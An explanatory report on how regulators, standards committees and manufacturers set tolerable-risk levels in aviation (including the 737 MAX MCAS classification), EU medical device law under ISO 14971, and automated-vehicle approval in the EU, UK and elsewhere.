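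Accidents also cause losses other than deaths. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, though radiation killed few people, if any. A reactor could meet both of the NRC's numerical objectives and still have a substantial chance of causing an evacuation on that scale. HSE wanted to combine deaths, abandoned land, emergency costs and political disruption in a single measure, but found no agreed way to value them. It instead used a reference accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, and compared its likelihood with that of an accident at Canvey Island.

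## Who owns aviation's one-in-a-billion target?

Aviation regulators use the same figure as the EU's railway regulation, about one in a billion per hour, for a failure that could destroy an airliner. The law itself uses the words "extremely improbable", which regulators translate into a number in non-binding guidance. Industry standards describe how to show that a design meets the number, and the manufacturer proposes which failures it applies to.

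### The law, the guidance and the industry standards

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations covers the systems on large aircraft, such as hydraulics, electronics and flight controls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the basic safety criteria in 1970. The current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects it to happen during the combined operating life of all aircraft of that type.

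An engineer can't compare a calculated probability with the words "extremely improbable," so the FAA offers a number. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that replaced one from 1988, a condition is extremely improbable if its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The circular has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies. The limit is approximate because data on component failures are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a calculated probability of three in a billion.

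The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching section, CS 25.1309, and similar guidance. EASA's *Certification Specifications (CSs) / Detailed Specifications (DSs)* lists Amendment 28, from December 2023, as the latest version of CS-25. Manufacturers usually want approval in both the United States and Europe, and many asked the FAA to follow the European wording more closely in 2024, which it mostly did.

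The methods come from SAE International, a standards body for aerospace and vehicle engineers. Its *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development process, and its *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety analysis. SAE presents ARP4761A as one systematic process and accepts that others may be equally effective. The FAA recognises these methods but doesn't require them.

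The regulators also revise their guidance when the industry documents change. EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* (2014) proposed such a revision after an earlier edition of ARP4754, and EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes further changes, including one on safety assessment standards.

Section 25.1309 does contain one probability, for latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen, such as a jammed backup valve. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000. The FAA had proposed a similar limit for a much wider group of latent failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected to the burden, and regulators in Brazil and Canada wanted the rule to match Europe's. The FAA then moved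 the wider limit into its guidance as an optional way to comply.

### Where the figure comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the Concorde programme. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, according to the FAA's history of the method. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from hazards in aircraft systems, and reasoned that such hazards should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours on Concorde.

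That limit covered the whole aircraft, so a designer would have had to analyse and add up every hazard to check it. The regulators found this impractical. When they carried the requirements over to other aircraft, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions caused by its systems and gave each an equal share:

0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour, or 1 in a billion

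The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The Joint Aviation Authorities, the European body that preceded EASA, started from the same accident rate and the same 10% share in its guidance, *AMJ25.1309*.

The accident rate came from experience, but the 100 catastrophic failure conditions it was divided among were an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause one accident per million hours, the rate originally estimated for all causes combined. Section 25.1309 limits the probability of each condition but not the total.

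The number and the words can also conflict. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour then has about a 26% chance of happening at least once, so it is hard to say that nobody expects it to happen.

The FAA does not treat the one-in-a-billion figure as an accident-rate goal. It has kept the figure because, in its view, aircraft designed with it and the accompanying design rules have proved acceptably safe in service. That record supports the figure better than the original derivation does.

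### The scale of severity

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to the worst class of failure. The FAA's guidance ties each class to a highest acceptable probability:

| Class | Typical effect | Probability term | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
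| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew cannot reliably do their tasks, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

Each step in severity from minor to catastrophic lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100. The rule that no single failure may be the cause applies only to catastrophic outcomes, so a manufacturer that reclassifies an outcome from catastrophic to hazardous is allowed a probability 100 times higher and may also be able to leave out a backup.

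### From a function to a fault tree

Suppose a manufacturer is designing an electronic system that controls an airliner's pitch, the angle of its nose up or down. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the system's functions and consider what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong in each phase of flight. They would class a complete loss of pitch control as catastrophic.

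They then draw a fault tree for the loss of control. Suppose two independent channels can each control the pitch, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The calculation is:

chance that both fail on one flight = 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

average per flight hour = 0.00000001 ÷ 10 = 0.000000001

The design just meets the one-in-a-billion target. Suppose the backup channel can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, there is a 1% chance that it has failed. The probability of losing both channels is then 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times too high. To meet the target, mechanics would have to check the channel every ten hours, or the manufacturer could add a monitor that warns the crew when it fails.

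The multiplication assumes that the channels are independent, which they are not if both depend on one power supply. Even if engineers calculate that the power supply fails only once in 10 billion hours, ten times better than the one-in-a-billion target, the design still breaks the rule against single failures. The FAA expects designers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It makes an exception where any experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur, but a manufacturer may not use a probability to argue for the exception. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the circular that the FAA replaced in 2024, already contained this principle.

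This arithmetic does not cover software and design mistakes. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in the requirements, design and code. The rigour required depends on the severity class, much as a higher safety integrity level brings stricter software rules under IEC 61508. Setting the class too low can therefore weaken the probability target, the design rules and the software checks.

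### What the manufacturer decides

The manufacturer classifies each failure condition, estimates the probabilities and chooses how to demonstrate compliance. The FAA must agree before it approves the aircraft, and it advises manufacturers to seek agreement early. The agency calls the classification "necessarily qualitative".

A hazardous failure may kill a "relatively small number" of people other than the flight crew. In its draft, the FAA explained that this meant one person. Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier, Garmin and two industry associations considered this too restrictive, and the FAA dropped the explanation. It said that applicants had historically interpreted the phrase differently depending on aircraft size, the number of people on board and fleet size, and that it would continue to accept this.

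Canada's regulator wanted the opposite change, so that any death would count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would conflict with its past approvals and industry practice and make its definition differ from EASA's. The rules therefore allow a failure that would kill one passenger to be 100 times more frequent than one that would kill several.

Pilots' reactions are harder to judge. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if the crew did nothing may be classed as only "major" if they can easily correct it. The FAA lets manufacturers count on corrections that don't require exceptional skill or strength. But the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If specialists conclude that pilots will recognise a failure and can respond without excessive workload, manufacturers may treat the response as successful in their analysis.

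### How Boeing classified the 737 MAX software

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the airflow. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

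The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assumptions in September 2019. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The FAA allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and allows a single fault to cause it. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower, and the design could not have let one faulty sensor trigger it.

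Boeing's classification assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure to cut off the motor. Boeing's pilots tried this in a simulator, but they faced only the nose-down movement. The NTSB pointed out that a false sensor reading would also shake the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews of the crashed aircraft faced these alerts as well, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed.

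Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unintended activation within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the outcome catastrophic.

The crash risk depends heavily on the assumption about how pilots respond. If the sensor fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, pilots could mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times to keep the resulting crashes to no more than one per billion hours. If they failed once in ten times, the fault would cause a crash every million hours, 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

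The FAA could have rejected the classification, but it did not have a clear view of the system. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents it submitted. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased the maximum movement of the tail surface per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the failure in the same class.

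Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Congress passed a law that year telling the FAA to require clearer documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers should check that pilots will recognise a warning and can act in time, and consider what happens if they act late or not at all. The one-in-a-billion figure stayed the same, and the FAA still does not ask for a probability of pilot error.

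### Can anyone check a probability of one in a billion?

No test programme could confirm the figure. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of flying without seeing it. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years.

In *Rational Accidents*, John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, argues that calculation cannot fill this gap because it depends on judgments that nobody can verify to the required precision. Engineers have to judge whether their tests resemble real flight, whether failures are truly independent and whether they have thought of every way the system could fail. Downer accepts that modern airliners are extremely reliable, but he attributes this mainly to experience, since manufacturers change their designs slowly and correct the faults that accidents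 reveal over millions of hours of flight. A technology without such a record, such as a new kind of reactor or AI model, can't gain the same confidence by copying aviation's paperwork.

The FAA says that numerical analysis supplements engineering judgment but does not replace it, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Its rule against catastrophic single failures applies regardless of their probability. For simple, conventional systems, a manufacturer may show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable without calculating its probability, by relying on the design's redundancy and the service record of similar equipment.

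Service history can test the total rate of severe accidents caused by aircraft systems more easily than the limit for each failure condition. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year and their systems cause one severe accident per 10 million hours, investigators would see about five such accidents a year. A much higher rate would soon be obvious. A single failure condition at the one-in-a-billion limit would occur about once in 20 years, even if every airliner had the same system.

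The record also has to be relevant to the new design. The 737 had been flying for about 50 years when the MAX entered service, but earlier versions did not have MCAS. When manufacturers rely on similarity to an existing system, the FAA asks them to identify the differences and explain why that system's history still applies.

The problem is more acute for electric air taxis, because they have hardly any service history. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to those that carry passengers over congested areas. For new systems in general, the FAA advises building extra caution into the analysis or the design where there isn't enough data to validate the assumptions. The manufacturer can then collect data in service and relax some precautions, for example by lengthening the time between checks.

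## How does EU product law divide the task?

EU product law covers goods from toys and lifts to pacemakers. No government agency approves the design of most of these products in advance, whereas EASA does so for airliners. Lawmakers set safety aims, private committees write the technical detail, and manufacturers show that their products comply. Medical devices are the best test of this arrangement because European lawmakers and an international standards committee gave manufacturers conflicting instructions about how much risk they could accept.

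### From detailed directives to essential requirements

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical rules into law. A 1984 directive on lawnmower noise, for example, set a decibel limit for each range of cutting widths. National ministers had to agree on such directives unanimously, so negotiations took years.

In May 1985 the ministers adopted a resolution known as the New Approach. Lawmakers would agree only on essential requirements, the safety aims a product must meet before it may be sold, and European standards bodies would write the technical specifications. Manufacturers did not have to follow the specifications, but if they did, national authorities had to presume that their products met the essential requirements.

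The New Legislative Framework of 2008 kept this division, which also underlies the EU's AI Act. The framework consists mainly of a regulation on market inspections and the accreditation of testing bodies, and a decision with model clauses that lawmakers copy into later product laws. The clauses set out duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, and rules for notified bodies, the independent organisations that national authorities appoint to check certain products before sale.

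The process now has five steps:

1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, pass a law with essential requirements for a class of products.
2. The Commission asks one of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) for a standard to support the law.
3. A committee drafts the standard, and national members vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
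5. A manufacturer that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs how the Commission requests standards and publishes references to them. It also lets a member state or the Parliament object to a harmonised standard that does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

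According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, the law sets essential requirements that define the result to achieve or the hazard to deal with, but not the technical solution. These requirements must be precise enough to bind manufacturers even if no standard exists. A harmonised standard is only one way to meet them, and a manufacturer that follows one must still check whether it covers all the product's risks. Lawmakers also choose the checking procedure, which ranges from the manufacturer's own declaration to a full examination by a notified body.

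### An aim instead of a number

Directive 93/42/EEC, which governed most medical devices from the 1990s until 2021, contained a typically worded essential requirement. Manufacturers had to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible (inherently safe design and construction)".

EU product law sets some numerical limits. The toy safety rules limit how much lead may seep out of a toy, and a later directive limits the noise of lawnmowers. Each limit applies to something a laboratory can measure in one kind of product. The medical device directive had to cover contact lenses, heart valves and devices that nobody had invented yet, so a single limit on the risk of death would have made little sense. A patient with a failing heart may reasonably accept an operation that kills one person in 50, but nobody would accept that risk from a contact lens.

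The requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" does not specify when manufacturers have reduced it enough. Under the New Approach, the committee for medical devices could have specified this in a harmonised standard, but it wrote a process standard instead.

### ISO 14971 and the manufacturer's criteria

ISO 14971 applies the cycle in Guide 51 to medical devices and requires manufacturers to keep collecting information once a device is on sale. According to its scope, the current edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

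ISO's introduction gives the reason that doctors, hospitals, governments, patients and companies can each value the same risk differently. Like the 1990 edition of Guide 51, it says these judgments depend partly on the society concerned. The manufacturer, "as one of the stakeholders", judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO does not explain why the manufacturer should judge for the others, though it leaves the doctor and patient to decide whether to use a device on that patient.

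The manufacturer's top management first writes a policy for setting criteria. Edwin Bills, a long-standing member of the ISO working group, quotes the requirement in *ISO TR 24971:2020* that the policy must ensure the criteria are based on applicable regulations and international standards, and take account of the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns (Bills, 2020). The risk management plan for each device then contains the criteria.

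A company that makes infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein, might set a criterion of no more than one serious overdose in 50,000 treatments. If its engineers estimate one in 100,000, the pump meets the criterion. At that rate, 2 million treatments a year would still lead to about 20 serious overdoses.

According to Bills, many companies misunderstood the two stages. They drew a risk matrix, marked a line between acceptable and unacceptable cells, and called it their policy. Some still use one matrix for all their devices, although the acceptable risk should differ between types of device.

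### The conflict over the 2012 annexes

In Europe, manufacturers used ISO 14971 to support their claims of compliance with Directive 93/42/EEC and two related directives. In 2012 CEN published a new European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012. BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012) is the British version. The main text was identical to ISO's 2007 edition. The new material was in annexes that compared the standard with the directives and listed seven "content deviations" from Directive 93/42/EEC:

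| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | The directive, as CEN read it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may discard them | The manufacturer must reduce every risk, whatever its size |
| Acceptability threshold | The manufacturer sets it | The manufacturer may not apply one before reducing all risks as far as possible and weighing them against the benefits |
| Cost | The manufacturer may reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) | Economic considerations have no place |
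| Weighing risk against benefit | Needed only for risks that fail the criteria | Needed in every case |
| Design, guards, information | The manufacturer may stop once one measure makes the risk acceptable | The manufacturer must use all three, unless a further one would not improve safety |
| Safe design | ISO does not define it | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible |
| Warnings to users | They can reduce the risk | They do not reduce it |

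The second row conflicted with a central provision of the standard. In its 2007 edition, ISO wrote of acceptable risk, "That decision is left to the manufacturer." Under CEN's reading, the company could no longer stop improving its pump just because one overdose in 100,000 treatments was better than its own criterion.

The change in the third row removed the other usual reason to stop reducing risk, which is cost. Suppose a second sensor would cut the pump's overdoses from 20 a year to 2. The company would probably have to fit it under either ALARP or the annexes. A third sensor would prevent only two more overdoses over the pumps' ten-year life, and fitting it to all of them would cost €30 million, or €15 million for each overdose prevented. The company could argue under ALARP that this cost was grossly disproportionate, but under the annexes it could not argue from cost at all.

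CEN's reading was open to challenge because, under the directive's preamble, references to reducing risk were to be interpreted in the light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". A preamble doesn't create obligations, but courts use it to interpret the articles and annexes that do. Manufacturers therefore had a legal argument that cost still counted, although on CEN's reading they and their notified bodies were supposed to ignore it.

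The annexes were only informative and could not change the directive, but in practice they limited the presumption of conformity. A company that followed only ISO 14971 could not rely on that presumption where the standard and the directive differed. In its text, BSI told manufacturers and the bodies checking them to include the essential requirements in the process themselves.

Manufacturers had trouble showing that they had reduced risks as far as possible, because the annexes removed the point at which they could stop and did not set another. Bills points out that a manufacturer can always add one more measure that brings some improvement, even an infinitesimal one, so proving this to an auditor is "difficult, if not impossible".

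### The 2017 Regulation and the 2019 edition

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, replaced Directive 93/42/EEC in 2021. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", a qualification the directive lacked. If the third sensor sometimes gives false alarms that interrupt treatment, and those interruptions would harm more patients than the sensor saves, the company may leave it out.

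The lawmakers also brought back the idea of acceptable risk. Under Annex I of the Regulation, manufacturers must manage risks so that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the whole device, "is judged acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who makes this judgement, but it is the manufacturer who must manage the risks. Annex I also lists safety information as a way to control risk, after design and protective measures, which settled the disagreement over warnings largely in ISO's favour.

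ISO also moved its medical device standard, ISO 14971, closer to the law. Under the 2007 edition, a company had to consider a device's benefits only if the overall residual risk failed its criteria. Since 2019, it must always evaluate that risk in relation to the benefits. A note in the 2019 edition lists three approaches a company's policy may take: reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, as low as reasonably achievable, or as far as possible without harming the benefit-risk ratio. The third is the EU's wording. A company that sells the same device in several regions needs a policy that satisfies the law in each.

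People closely involved in the revision disagreed about how much it solved. Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group, wrote shortly before publication that no content deviations remained between the new edition and the Regulation (van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*). Bills thought the Regulation had not improved matters much, because it didn't define the benefit-risk ratio or explain how to reach "as far as possible". Both can be right, because the two texts no longer contradict each other but neither specifies how much risk is acceptable. They are consistent partly because ISO requires manufacturers to follow the applicable law and the law requires them to reach an acceptable risk.

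van Vroonhoven did propose a way to find an end point. A company can look for international standards with state-of-the-art solutions to the same hazard, or for specific limits in local regulations. For risks that neither covers, it can fall back on a chart of probability and severity.

This also lets cost influence the decision indirectly. ISO defines the state of the art as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced technology. If no competitor fits a third sensor because it costs too much, a company should not argue that the sensor is too expensive, but it can argue that good practice doesn't include one. The definition of benefit is stricter, since it covers effects on patients' health, their care and public health, and does not mention savings for the manufacturer.

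In May 2022 the Commission cited the 2019 edition, with a European amendment, in the Official Journal, so it is now a harmonised standard under the Regulation.

### What manufacturers decide, and who checks

The manufacturer now has less freedom than ISO's 2007 text suggested but still makes most of the decisions that determine how much risk patients bear. It writes the policy, sets the criteria, estimates the probabilities, decides which further measures are possible and judges whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. When lawmakers set only an aim and the standards committee only a process, the company that applies them has to set the tolerable-risk level.

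Product standards narrow this discretion for some hazards. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, limits the current that may leak from a device into a patient. In guidance on applying ISO 14971, ISO (2013) explained that a manufacturer may treat the residual risk from a hazard as acceptable if the device meets a product standard for that hazard, unless evidence such as accident reports or recalls suggests otherwise. The company can therefore use the standards committee's limit for the pump's leakage current, but it usually needs its own criterion for the software fault that causes an overdose.

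Notified bodies check the result for all but the lowest-risk devices. A manufacturer of ordinary walking frames can declare conformity by itself, but the maker of an infusion pump needs a certificate from a notified body, which audits the company's quality system and examines its technical documents, including the risk management file. The notified body can refuse the certificate if the company has skipped a hazard, estimated a probability without data or ignored a protective measure that its competitors use.

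This check limits the company's choice more than the IEC 61508 process does by itself. A second pump maker with a criterion of one overdose in 5,000 treatments could follow every step of ISO 14971, but a competent notified body would ask why its pump should be 20 times more dangerous than one already on sale. The comparison works less well for a new type of device with no competitors. It also can't show that the whole industry accepts too much risk, because the reviewer compares the device with the industry's own practice.

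The notified body has its own weaknesses as a judge of acceptable risk. The manufacturer chooses it and pays its fees. The Regulation sets no tolerable frequency for it to enforce, so two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same pump. National authorities can still order a dangerous device off the market, and courts can decide what "as far as possible" means, but they usually act after a device is already in use.

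### What the October 2026 proposal would change

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. It expects the average development time for a standard to fall from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Committees would face clearer deadlines, and manufacturers could use interim documents to support a claim of conformity before the full standard was ready.

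The change that matters most for tolerable risk concerns common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself in a legal act instead of leaving them to a standards committee (KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*). The Commission would use them as a fallback when harmonised standards are not available. Medical law already has them. In 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications that set minimum accuracy figures for some diagnostic tests, including HIV tests. These minimums limit how many infected people a test may miss, so the Commission was in effect deciding how much of that risk patients should bear.

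Wider use of common specifications could therefore move some decisions about risk from private committees and manufacturers to a public authority. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, calls for clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in how those decisions are made, and argues that harmonised standards should remain the main route. The rules may also become inconsistent, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on common specifications contains a different procedure for several existing product laws.

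The Commission could also send requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Open-source groups welcome this because many important software standards come from bodies without official EU recognition (ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026)). A different organisation would bring different members, whose interests would affect any limit its committee chose.

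Other provisions would require standards organisations to publish a list of the participants behind each standard and do more to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. In the SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business groups welcomed the aims but called for a stronger voice. The Commission also wants free access to standards that support EU law, following rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. Patients' groups could then read the limits in a harmonised standard without buying it, but they would still not see a manufacturer's own criteria, which are in its internal files.

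None of the changes that EUbusiness lists would require a committee, the Commission or a manufacturer to publish a tolerable-risk level. If a committee met its new deadline with another process standard, the choice of level would stay where ISO 14971 leaves it now. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. The Commission is also revising the New Legislative Framework, as part of a planned package that CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* describes.

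## Who decides when an automated car is safe enough?

Cars are an exception in EU product law, because a national authority must approve each type before the manufacturer may sell it. Automated cars also need approval for their driving system. The European Commission has published an example limit for such systems, one death in 10 million hours of driving, but manufacturers may use a different criterion. British and UN rules compare the system with a competent human driver. American federal rules contain no criterion for automated driving.

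### Harm without a fault

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle and changing its prediction of where she was going. No sensor or computer had failed, but the system's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, was not watching the road.

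Carmakers already had ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as built but misjudges the scene. ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency may be in the specification, if it doesn't account for people crossing the road anywhere, or in performance, if a camera can't detect a dark coat at night.

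The car industry's term for a risk that is not tolerable is "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines it as a risk that people would judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which is as open to interpretation as Guide 51's reference to the values of society.

A developer who follows ISO 21448 first considers what harm the system could do while working normally. Automatic braking, for example, could stop the car for a shadow under a bridge, and the driver behind could run into the car. The developer then looks for conditions that trigger this behaviour, such as low sun, and either improves the system or restricts where and when the system may drive. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios one by one, but they need long periods of driving and simulation to find the ones they haven't thought of.

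### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

Under ISO 21448, the developer has to specify "acceptance criteria for the residual risk" (clause 6.5). The developer then derives a validation target, the number of test hours or miles needed to show that the system meets those criteria, as *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) explains.

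Suppose a company decides to tolerate at most one injury from needless braking in 10 million hours of driving. If one needless stop in 100 causes an injury, the system may brake needlessly at most once in 100,000 hours. To be 95% confident that the system meets that rate, the company needs about three times as many hours without a needless stop, so its validation target is about 300,000 hours. A criterion ten times stricter would raise the target to 3 million hours.

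ISO 21448 mentions several principles that a developer could use to set the criterion for tolerable risk, but doesn't require any particular one. They include ALARP, the French GAMAB principle, minimum endogenous mortality and positive risk balance, which requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm overall than human drivers do.

These principles can give very different limits. For someone who rides for an hour a day, the 1 in 100,000 a year allowed under minimum endogenous mortality is one death in about 36 million hours. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is one death in about 3 million hours. The comparison is rough because the second figure includes pedestrians and people in other cars, but a developer's choice of principle could make the limit about 12 times stricter or looser.

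Experts also disagree about how to do the calculation. In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) examined the quantitative validation that ISO 21448 requires or suggests, and proposed changes to the standard's risk terms.

Later ISO documents deal with automated driving more directly. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), on testing with driving scenarios, includes an informative annex on positive risk balance. ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of automated driving systems, covering design, testing and monitoring after release. It applies to systems that drive themselves under limited conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, eight months after publication.

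### Positive risk balance

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by former constitutional court judge Udo di Fabio. It presented 20 guidelines in June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Under the second rule in the commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), authorities may license automated systems only if the systems promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out introducing the system.

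According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission also went beyond permitting such cars and considered automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission's third rule makes the state responsible for the safety of the systems it licenses, so the decision is not left to manufacturers.

The rule doesn't specify how large the reduction must be, or how to compare different kinds of harm. A system that brakes more readily than people do might halve the number of deaths but cause more neck injuries in rear-end collisions. Whether its balance is positive then depends on how many neck injuries are judged as bad as one death. Someone also has to decide whether to measure harm per mile, per hour or per journey.

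### The EU's indicative figure

The European Commission put this comparison into law in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under Annex II, the manufacturer must "define the acceptance criteria", taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where this information is available.

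In a footnote, the Commission suggests that manufacturers could consider a criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 driverless taxis, each running 4,000 hours a year, would cause about four deaths a year. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable services.

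Because the criterion is set per hour rather than per kilometre, it allows slower vehicles to cause more deaths over the same distance. At one death in 10 million hours, a shuttle that averages 20 km/h could cause five deaths per billion kilometres and still meet the criterion, while a motorway coach that averages 100 km/h could cause only one.

The JRC, the Commission's science service, confirms in its guidance that the manufacturer may choose the metric, such as deaths, injuries, collisions or the energy of an impact. It also notes that the footnote's figure comes from the accident record of all drivers and so doesn't reflect how well careful ones perform. Manufacturers may take account of the public's low tolerance for crashes involving automated vehicles, and the JRC suggests tightening the criteria over time.

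The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in its feedback on the draft that the reference to accident data was too loose. It wanted recent data for the same area and service, because relying on old national averages for many kinds of vehicle could allow valet parking to become more dangerous than it is now. The French transport ministry has calculated reference accident rates from its national database, with separate figures for buses and coaches, using a method described in DGITM (2022).

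The approval authority still has to accept the result. It audits the manufacturer's safety management, reviews its arguments and can order tests. It also has firmer limits for particular situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the system must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A committee or authority can test such limits on a track in an afternoon, but it cannot test a death rate that way.

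In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* removed the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year per type for automated valet parking and added technical requirements for it. The manufacturer still sets the acceptance criteria.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no numerical safety threshold. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without them. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

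The phrase is close to one in British criminal law, under which a motorist drives carelessly if their driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Magistrates apply that test to one driver after one incident, whereas a manufacturer has to apply it in advance to every situation its software may meet.

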